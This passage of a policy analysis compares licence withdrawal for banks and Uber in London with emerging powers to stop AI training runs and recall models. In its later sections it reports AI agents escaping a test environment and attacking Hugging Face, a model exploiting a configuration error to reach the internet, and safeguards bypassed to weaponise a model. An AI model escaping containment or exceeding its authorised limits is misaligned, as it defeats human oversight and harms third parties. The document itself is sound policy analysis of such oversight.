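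Not every firm has a suitable activity to lose. With these numbers, the activity must be worth at least 200 to the firm, and losing it must not cost others more than 150. The most profitable activities may well be the ones that others depend on most. The offence must also have occurred in the activity that the regulator can stop without too much harm to others. If it occurred elsewhere, stopping this activity would prevent almost no harm, and the regulator would weigh a deterrent value of 50 against a cost of 90.

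New York's threat to suspend Standard Chartered's dollar clearing was a threat of partial withdrawal, although the bank's New York branch did little else. Partial withdrawal can also have a larger effect than the regulator intends, because depositors may take the loss of one permission as a sign that worse is coming and move their money elsewhere.

### Triggers and the people who control them

A law can try to solve the problem of time inconsistency by making withdrawal automatic, for example by requiring the regulator to withdraw the licence of any firm convicted of a certain crime. But the prosecutor still chooses the charge. A prosecutor who cares about the same harms as the regulator will compare 170 with 500 and choose a charge that doesn't trigger withdrawal. The firm can predict that the prosecutor will be lenient in place of the regulator, so it breaks the rule just as it did before.

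TD Bank's 2024 plea may be an example. Warren's claim that prosecutors chose the charges to avoid a charter hearing is an inference, but they would have had an incentive to do so whatever their motives were.

Letting prosecutors rather than regulators decide on leniency also has drawbacks. Prosecutors know less than a bank's regulator about the effects of closing the bank, and a plea agreement involves no public hearing at which an official has to explain why the firm should keep its licence.

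A regulator given the choice won't necessarily be severe either. Warren, relying on a press report, says the OCC found that TD employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, and that in 2017 the OCC reprimanded the bank privately instead of fining it.

Sometimes the firm controls the trigger. For example, a US bank that reports its losses late delays the 90-day deadline for closing it. A trigger that nobody could influence would avoid both problems, but it would also apply to a firm that broke the rule by accident, however much harm closing it did.

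### Licences that run out

The passage of time is one trigger that neither a firm nor a nervous official can influence. A firm whose licence has no end date stays in business if the regulator does nothing, but when a licence expires, a regulator that wants to spare the firm has to decide to renew it.

Renewal can also put the burden of proof on the firm. Transport for London licenses minicab operators for five years or any shorter period it considers appropriate. It must grant a licence if it is satisfied on several points, including that the operator is a "fit and proper person". It can refuse one if it has serious doubts, without having to prove that the operator is unfit. Melbourne's regulator applied a similar test to Crown.

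A short licence can bring the decision forward to when closure would still do little harm. TfL first licensed Uber in May 2012, for five years. At the end of 2012, about 300 drivers in London were using its app, according to Uber's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018). By February 2018 about 48,000 had registered, and some 3.6 million people took a trip in one 12-week period. If the first licence had lasted one year, TfL would have decided on renewal when closing Uber would have affected few Londoners.

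However, reviewing every small operator each year would take a lot of staff, and most of them will never become important. A regulator can also put off a hard decision by granting a very short licence while it investigates, as TfL did twice with Uber.

### Uber's two refusals in London

Uber applied to renew its licence in February 2017. TfL was still looking into several concerns, so it renewed the licence for four months. On 22 September 2017 it refused a further renewal. Burnett and Supperstone (2019), in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court*, summarise its reasons. TfL believed that Uber had misled it in 2014 about how the company took bookings. Uber also had software called Greyball that could help it evade regulators, and TfL thought the company had acted irresponsibly on public safety matters, such as reporting possible crimes to the police.

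At first Uber fought the decision in public, and its petition attracted almost a million signatures. Chief Magistrate Emma Arbuthnot later said that the company had "tried to whip up public outcry", according to HuffPost's *Uber 'On Probation' After Winning 15-Month Licence In London*. Uber also appealed to her court, and the appeal allowed it to keep operating. It was still disputing TfL's complaints in January 2018, but by the hearing in June it accepted that the refusal had been justified and said it regretted its first reaction.

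Uber had also changed how it ran the London business:

- It had appointed three independent directors, one of them as chair, and set up a committee of the board to oversee the licence.
- Its American parent company had agreed that the London board could report concerns to TfL without asking permission.
- It had adopted policies on reporting breaches to TfL and possible crimes to the police, and had promised to tell TfL about important changes before making them.
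- It had introduced 24-hour telephone support and limits on drivers' hours, as ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London* reports.

TfL no longer opposed a licence, although its lawyers tested Uber's evidence. Arbuthnot found that Uber had been unfit when TfL refused the licence but had since become fit. She granted a 15-month licence so that TfL could see whether Uber's changes worked.

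A group representing London's black cab drivers challenged her decision in the High Court, arguing among other things that she had really granted a probationary licence, which the law does not allow. Burnett and Supperstone rejected this argument. A court may grant a short licence with conditions, but only to an operator it already considers fit.

Uber's new arrangements soon failed to deal with a serious problem. From August 2018, a flaw in its app let people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers under those drivers' names. According to Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020), 24 people committed this fraud, on 14,788 trips. Uber found one case by November, believed it had fixed the software and later gave TfL the impression that the problem was over. An audit then missed 13 of the drivers. The board, which Uber had strengthened to catch such problems,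 did not learn of the fraud until 25 March 2019.

In September 2019 TfL gave Uber a two-month licence with extra conditions while it sought more information (TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019)). On 25 November it refused, for the second time, to renew the licence. TfL praised improvements in Uber's culture and leadership, but said that all the trips in the photo fraud had been uninsured (TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019)). Another fault had let suspended or dismissed drivers open new accounts. An outside review commissioned by TfL also found that Uber managed software changes less well than a company in its position should.

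Uber appealed again and operated for another ten months. It improved its software testing, and consultants for each side concluded that its systems were now adequate. Staff began checking every driver's documents at least four times. Breaches of the regulations fell from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. But new problems came to light, including three drivers whose accounts Uber had left open after incidents of sexual misconduct in 2016 and 2017. TfL's director of licensing told the court that it was still "relatively early days".

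In September 2020 Judge Tanweer Ikram found that Uber had mishandled the photo fraud but had not tried to cover it up. He found the company fit and granted it an 18-month licence with conditions. TfL itself then granted a licence for two and a half years in March 2022 (The Independent), and another that runs until March 2027 (TaxiPoint, *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027*, 2024).

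### Did the refusals change Uber?

TfL and London's mayor both thought that refusing Uber a licence had changed how it operated, though each had a decision to defend. The Mayor of London (2018) said that Uber had been "forced to overhaul" its operations. Fortune (2020) quotes TfL as saying that the second refusal had led to a number of safety improvements.

Some of the changes began before the refusals. Uber promised TfL better governance in August 2017, seven weeks before the first refusal, and nine months before the second it launched a programme to eliminate breaches. But its licence had less than two months to run when it made the August promise, so the deadline may already have influenced it. Uber's chair also told the court that TfL's outside review had sped up the improvements to Uber's software management. The refusals probably made Uber change faster and further than it otherwise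 would have, but the photo fraud shows that new committees and policies don't always change what a company does.

TfL used its power both times, so it did not show forbearance. The courts did not clearly show forbearance either, because each judge found that the grounds for refusal no longer existed.

### Staying open during an appeal

Uber's right to keep operating during an appeal also made it easier for TfL to refuse its licence. Under the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*, a decision that would make a lawful business unlawful does not take effect until any appeal is over. TfL could therefore refuse the licence without immediately disrupting passengers' travel.

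In the small model, suppose the larger firm has a 10 percent chance of losing its appeal. A refusal then causes expected harm of 50 to others, a tenth of the full 500, and prevents expected harm of 12. If the refusal is also worth 50 as a deterrent, its total value is 62, so the regulator refuses. A firm that would pay the usual fine if it won its appeal faces an expected penalty of 117.5, which is more than it gains by breaking the rule. If the chance of losing rose above about 13 percent, the regulator would go back to imposing a fine. A deterrent value of 50 is generous, though, because firms will stop fearing a regulator whose refusals never last.

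The public bears the risk while an appeal is pending. If TfL was right about passenger safety in November 2019, an unfit operator carried passengers for ten more months. TfL can suspend or revoke a licence immediately for public safety, but that exception does not expressly cover a refusal to renew.

Appeals of this kind may also encourage firms to put off fixing expensive faults until the regulator refuses their licence, because the court decides whether the operator is fit on the day of the hearing. Uber won in 2020 without arguing that TfL's decision had been wrong at the time. Going to court costs a firm little by comparison (the court ordered Uber to pay £374,770 towards TfL's costs). Delay still carries some risk, because past misconduct counts and some breaches are serious enough to prove that an operator is unfit. Even so, a refusal followed by a long appeal is probably better at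 getting one firm to fix its faults than at deterring other firms.

A bank could not easily use the same protection, because large depositors would be unlikely to wait ten months for a judgment.

### Someone else to serve the customers

Withdrawing a licence does less harm if customers can switch to another firm. TaxiPoint lists Bolt, Addison Lee and FREENOW among Uber's rivals in London. Uber's drivers could have switched too, because drivers and vehicles are licensed separately from operators (Business Motoring, *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences*). It is less clear whether those rivals could have replaced Uber quickly, because it had 45,000 drivers in 2020.

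If customers can't switch to another firm, a new operator may be able to take over the existing one. Governments took over most of the failed banks in Brown and Dinç's study of emerging markets. But a takeover requires money and skilled staff, and a state takeover can leave the government regulating its own business. It may also make the next withdrawal harder, since no bank that a government already owned lost its licence in that study.

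Customers who can leave easily may leave too soon, as Arthur Andersen's clients did. A regulator in such an industry may be unable to threaten withdrawal without destroying the firm, even though withdrawal itself would be easy to carry out.

### Who answers for the harm?

A narrow remit makes withdrawal easier to use, because a regulator may ignore harm that falls outside its responsibilities. If 350 of the 500 in harm in the small model fell on people in other countries, a regulator that considered only its own public would count only 150 and withdraw the licence. The other 350 would still happen, so the narrow remit doesn't make withdrawal wiser. Differences in remit may help explain why New York threatened Standard Chartered while federal agencies were still talking.

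Uber's case complicates this explanation, because most of the harm from closing its London business would have fallen on Londoners. The elected mayor still supported the first refusal, saying that everyone must follow the rules "no matter how big or powerful they are". Nearly a million people signed Uber's petition, but black-cab drivers, who had an interest in weakening a competitor, campaigned against the company. An official who answers to the public may therefore face pressure to close a large firm as well as to spare it.

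The legal test can matter as much as the regulator's remit. Prosecutors in the United States have to consider harm to bystanders when deciding whether to charge a company. The "fit and proper" test is about the operator's own qualities, and Ikram did not weigh the harm of closing Uber in his reasons. He mentioned its 45,000 drivers and 3 million customers, but counted that scale against Uber because it brought greater risks and required better systems.

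Such a test could force a regulator to close a firm that society badly needs. In London, the right to fix faults during an appeal made this less likely.

### When rivals share the fault

Withdrawal is harder to use when many firms have the same fault, because there may be no sound rival to take over the business. Brown and Dinç found that the governments they studied were slower to act when the whole banking system was weak, although they note that in theory a regulator could also have reason to act more aggressively then, to stop trouble from spreading.

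Brown and Dinç suggest that the 2008 crisis may fit the same pattern. US regulators found a solution fairly quickly for Bear Stearns, an investment bank that got into difficulty early on. By October, when many banks were in trouble, the government had approved a $700 billion rescue programme. Brown and Dinç thought it too early to draw firm conclusions, and the two responses differed in many other ways.

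Officials can also judge misconduct by a lower standard when the whole industry shares the fault. Ikram treated forged documents as an industry-wide challenge and was satisfied that Uber was doing what could be expected of a reasonable business in its sector. The photo fraud, by contrast, came from a weakness in Uber's own app, and TfL made it a central reason for the second refusal.

A regulator could set different renewal dates for firms so that it judges them one at a time, even when several share a fault. Rivals might then be able to take over the customers of a firm that was refused renewal. The drawback is unfairness, since two firms with the same fault could face very different decisions just because one licence expired first.

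### How strong is the evidence?

This list of features is inferred from only a few cases, and several features usually occur together. London's minicab licence expires, lets operators keep working during an appeal, requires the operator to be fit and proper, and covers a service with several providers, so Uber's history can't show how much each feature mattered. A better test would compare similar licences that differ in only one feature.

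| Feature | Likely effect on withdrawal from a large firm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can withdraw one activity | Easier | Weak: the argument rests on invented numbers and a threat that New York did not carry out |
| Withdrawal is automatic | Easier only if nobody who fears closure controls the trigger | Moderate on the incentive to avoid the trigger, weak on prosecutors' motives |
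| The licence expires unless renewed | Easier | Moderate: TfL twice refused Uber, but other features may explain this |
| Customers can move, or someone else can run the service | Easier, though customers may leave before a decision | Moderate: several cases and the study of emerging-market banks agree |
| The firm operates during an appeal | Refusal is easier, but actual closure is less likely | Weak: one firm and two appeals |
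| The regulator answers for the wider harm | Usually harder | Weak: New York's threat fits, but Uber's case is mixed |
| Many licensees share the fault | Harder | Fairly strong for failing banks, weak for misconduct |

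## Which powers over AI training and deployment work like a licence?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires AI developers to get a licence before training a model, but both have powers that can take a released model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, a leading AI developer, which then had to switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks. Powers to stop a training run or close a developer exist mainly as proposals in Congress.

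### Developer, training run or released model

To build an advanced model, a developer first needs access to thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model on huge amounts of data and finally releases it to customers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, points out that a government could require a licence at any of these stages. It could also license the company itself. Since chips matter to a regulator mainly for the training they make possible, permission can cover three main things:

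- the developer, which could not do AI business without permission, much as a bank can't operate without a charter
- the training run, which is the long computation that turns an empty program into a capable model
- the released model, which the developer could not offer to customers without permission.

A regulator should find it easiest to withdraw permission for a single released model, because the rest of the developer's business continues. When Anthropic switched off its two newest models, its older ones stayed available. In the small model, this is like withdrawing permission for one activity, which harms others much less than withdrawing the whole licence.

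However, permission to release a model doesn't cover what happens before release. Smith gives the example of a poorly secured computing cluster, from which a rival country steals a model as soon as the developer has trained it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*). This happened during a test, so a rule that covered only releases would not have prevented it.

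Withdrawal after release also works only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and modify it. An authority could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not retrieve existing ones. Withholding permission for these models is therefore useful only before release.

### What the European Commission can do

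Under the EU's AI Act, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model, but they have to document how it works, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transitional period, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so a developer's newest model may face enforcement before its older ones do.

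The Commission's strongest power applies to models that have already been released. On 11 September 2026, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the harshest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned it publicly in connection with particular incidents.

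A recall would normally come at the end of a series of steps. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the early ones:

1. The Commission's AI Office sends the developer a formal request for information. It must give the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

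After that, the Commission can demand corrective measures, the most severe of which are withdrawal and recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Some concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By October the Commission was reviewing replies. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

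These steps resemble the enforcement pyramid. They give the Commission time to collect evidence that could survive a court challenge, but they also give the developer time to negotiate while the model stays on the market. A recall would apply only in Europe, so the developer could keep offering the model elsewhere and training its successor. New York's threat to Standard Chartered was limited in the same way, since the bank could have lost its branch there but not its business in Asia.

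The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed it. Signing is therefore not a condition of doing business, so threatening to remove a company from the list of signatories doesn't give the Commission the leverage that threatening to withdraw a licence would.

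### The US order against Anthropic

The US government began controlling AI releases before it had clear legal power to do it. In the spring of 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

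On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Mondaq's legal note *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warned that taking part might still be close to compulsory in practice, because a developer that refused would risk reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

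Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and warns companies that had built Fable into their software to expect interruptions.

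Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time, it created a new licence requirement for something Anthropic was already doing. This had the same effect as a regulator withdrawing a bank's licence, but Commerce did not have to hold a hearing or wait for a conviction.

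The facts behind the order were in dispute. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could also find.

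### Is using a model an export?

It is also doubtful whether export law gave Commerce this power. Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but fits a model's weights best. Anthropic's weights stay on its servers, so a control on them would affect few people except its foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government. To cut off ordinary users, Commerce had to treat using the model as an export.

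Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt this. Under the export rules, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not count as a release. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

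Commerce could reply that a rival can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability, by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code. Yet the rules on releases to foreigners exclude finished programs. In January the House had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

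A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. On 26 June Commerce allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). On 30 June it removed the licence requirement for both models, so the courts may never decide the case. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models (Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

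The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

For a little over two weeks, the United States had a working licence requirement for two released models. It worked much faster than anything in the AI Act, but it had no published standard for which models were unacceptable. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that the order amounted to the mandatory approval that Trump's executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. Anthropic had an obvious interest in attacking the order, but it did not object to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent process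 set out in law, and Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should create one.

### Duties that don't amount to a licence

A duty to register or be audited is a licence only if an authority can refuse or cancel the registration, or bar a developer that fails its audit from releasing a model. California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the safety of frontier models. New York requires developers to register, so the state knows who is developing these models. Illinois requires audits, which can reveal whether a developer follows its own safety plans.

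New York came closer to having a power over model releases. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed rewriting the state's RAISE Act using the language of California's law. According to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, her version removed higher penalties and key measures on potentially harmful models.

The White House accord of September 2026 gives an authority even less to withdraw. Six large technology companies promised safety checks, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026), it contains no limits that a court could enforce, and the companies can largely choose their own auditors. A company that broke its promise might suffer embarrassment but would keep all its existing rights.

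The accord could still lead to something firmer. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Clayton said the force was considering mandatory incident reports (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Such reports would help a regulator discover violations (p in the small model) but would not let it stop anything.

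### Early licensing proposals

Proposals to license AI developers in the United States were already common in 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for advanced models. OpenAI and others suggested requiring licences only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

Smith's legal analysis describes three designs for licensing AI. A developer might need one licence before it starts, and have to meet conditions throughout training and release to keep it. Each stage might instead need its own licence, so that Microsoft would need one for its data centre and OpenAI would need others to train a model there and to release it. Or the government might license only the release, and refuse the licence if the developer had trained the model unsafely. The third design requires the fewest decisions from the regulator,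 but the regulator decides only after the developer has paid for training and after any theft or accident during training has happened.

The campaign group ControlAI has a more detailed version of separate licences. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an independent agency would issue three kinds:

- a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train
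- a compute licence for any data centre or cloud provider that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second
- an application licence for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model.

A data centre at the second threshold would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. ControlAI's proposal would therefore require licences for many data centres that are too small to train a covered model in a reasonable time. This would burden them, but it would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting its training across smaller sites. It would also give the regulator a second way to stop a training run, since a developer that ignored the loss of its own licence would still need a data centre to train in. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous model or application.

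In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to take part in the tests and hand over materials such as code and weights. The duty described there does not include passing the tests, so the department might have no power to stop a developer that cooperated fully from releasing a model that did badly.

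### What Congress was considering in late 2026

By late 2026 members of Congress had made several newer proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces the FRONTIER Act to a draft its sponsors published in early June, several weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act came days after the disclosure, and its sponsors cited the attack. The proposals differ in what the government could stop and who would decide.

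| Proposal | Object of permission | What the government could stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training run and released model | Development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mainly the released model | Operation of a system linked to catastrophic harm | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
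| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training run and released model | All advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists, and any release of superintelligence | Congress, by passing the law |
| National AI Charter Act (an outline, not yet a bill) | Developer, and released models that are high-risk | The company's right to operate | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest |

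The FRONTIER Act comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the bill as unusual because it would cover a developer's internal use of a model. The government could therefore have used the bill's power during an incident like the one at Hugging Face. But it could use that power only when there was an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore its safety plan for years without creating such a risk, just as a US bank can break many laws without giving grounds for closure. The developer would face other penalties under the bill, but the government would not clearly be allowed to stop its work.

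The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Accounts differ on whether the Department of Homeland Security could act as soon as it thought a system capable of catastrophic harm or only after certain catastrophic incidents. In the second case, it could only prevent a repetition. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's AI revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, while a full year of fines would take about 15 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion a year.

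Only the charter proposal would license developers as governments license banks. Representative Pramila Jayapal modelled it on national bank charters, and developers would have to renew their charters every ten years (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). A developer that received its charter while it was small could become much harder to close before its first renewal, as Uber did during its first London licence.

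Jayapal would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would keep AI companies out of businesses such as search and banking. She presents these rules as limits on market power. They would also reduce the harm of withdrawing a charter, because closing an AI company would not shut down a search engine or a cloud provider.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law by the start of December. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, but Trump can still veto bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

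### Would licensing leave fewer developers?

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against licensing. One of their main objections is that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the most advanced models. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws, and the companies that build the models would gain more influence over public debate. Narayanan and Kapoor consider lobbying for licences an example of regulatory capture.

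Concentration would also make a licence harder to withdraw, so a badly designed licensing system could weaken its own main threat. Suppose that closing a developer with healthy rivals would do 150 of harm to others. In the small model, the regulator would withdraw the licence, because withdrawal is worth 170. If the cost of complying with the licensing system drove out some of those rivals and raised the harm to 200, the regulator would impose a fine instead.

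Supporters can reply that a high threshold exempts small companies. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have no new duties. This protects companies that build ordinary products, but it is less help to a challenger trying to compete with the largest developers, which would have to meet the full requirements as soon as it caught up. Smith thinks licensing may be effective but warns that excessively complex rules could entrench a few powerful companies. That risk is a good reason to keep a licence simple and cheap to obtain, but it doesn't rule out licensing.

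Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a government could enforce a licence requirement, because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, or by half about every 15 months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about eight and a half years. So many people could then afford to train one that no government could police them all, and licensing would have helped for only a few years.

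This is a strong argument against relying on licences to prevent anyone from having a given ability. It is a weaker argument against using licences to discipline the largest developers, which are well known, have thousands of employees and huge data centres, and can't easily train in secret. Regulators would still need to revise any fixed threshold as methods improve. Under the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models, but Congress would have to approve it, which could take too long.

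### Should regulators license models or companies?

Approving each model before release would resemble the way governments approve new medicines, but the comparison is imperfect. A medicine has a fixed composition and a company tests it against a particular illness, whereas people use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody tested. The developer can also change the model's safeguards after release. Smith says the science of testing AI is still in its infancy, and that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after releasing a model.

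A regulator could therefore license a dangerous model in good faith. Withdrawing the licence later would draw attention to the regulator's mistake, which is one reason for forbearance in Morrison and White's theory. Smith proposes attaching continuing conditions to the licence, such as monitoring how people use the model and reporting problems. The regulator can then withdraw the licence because of what the developer did after release, without admitting that its first decision was wrong.

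The test for withdrawal also has to allow for some safeguard failures. Anthropic says that no developer can make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow weakness, almost all new releases would stop. A rule that every model breaks would leave the regulator free to choose its targets. Commerce reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. A more usable rule would state how easy the safeguards must be to bypass, and how much harm must follow, before the government can act.

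A licence for the company would avoid some of these problems. The regulator would not have to decide which models count as advanced. It could instead examine the developer's security, internal tests and honesty in reporting accidents, which affect every model the developer builds. London's transport regulator did something similar when it asked whether Uber was a "fit and proper" operator. But withdrawing a company's licence would stop all its models at once, including models that were not involved in the breach and that hospitals or software companies may depend on.

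A government could combine the two by placing the duties on the company but withdrawing permission one model at a time, which is fairly close to what the AI Act does. This approach would work well for a fault in one model, such as weak safeguards against hacking. It would be less effective against a developer whose security is poor throughout, because after its newest model was recalled, the same people would still be training the next one in the same data centre.

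## Would such powers be used against the largest AI developers?

A government with the necessary powers would probably be willing to stop a training run at one of the largest AI developers, or to withdraw a new model for a few weeks. It seems much less likely to close a developer, or to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products. The US government has forced Anthropic's two newest models off the general market for 18 days, but no government has closed a leading developer. Predictions therefore rely heavily on that episode, on pauses that developers chose, and on what regulators have done to banks, casinos and minicab firms.

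### Stopping a training run

When a government stops a training run, the developer bears most of the loss. Its chips may stand idle, it still has to pay its researchers, and its rivals may overtake it. Customers can keep using the models it has already released. In the small model's terms, the developer's loss (L) is large and the loss to others (C) is small, so the developer has reason to both fear the threat and believe it.

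OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of how disruptive a suspension would be. In July, a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running its most advanced models in its research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August.

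A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

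Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. But at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI says its stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its customers seem to have noticed little, because work on products for them continued (Fortune, 18 August 2026). Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is little for a company of OpenAI's size, but it excludes the delay to new models, which probably cost far more. The new monitoring is a permanent expense, and OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

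These pauses are evidence that a large developer can survive a stop of a few weeks, but almost no evidence of whether a regulator would order one, because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A company can also choose a pause it can withstand and end it when it likes. A regulator might need a longer pause and have to defend it in court against a developer that insists the danger is over.

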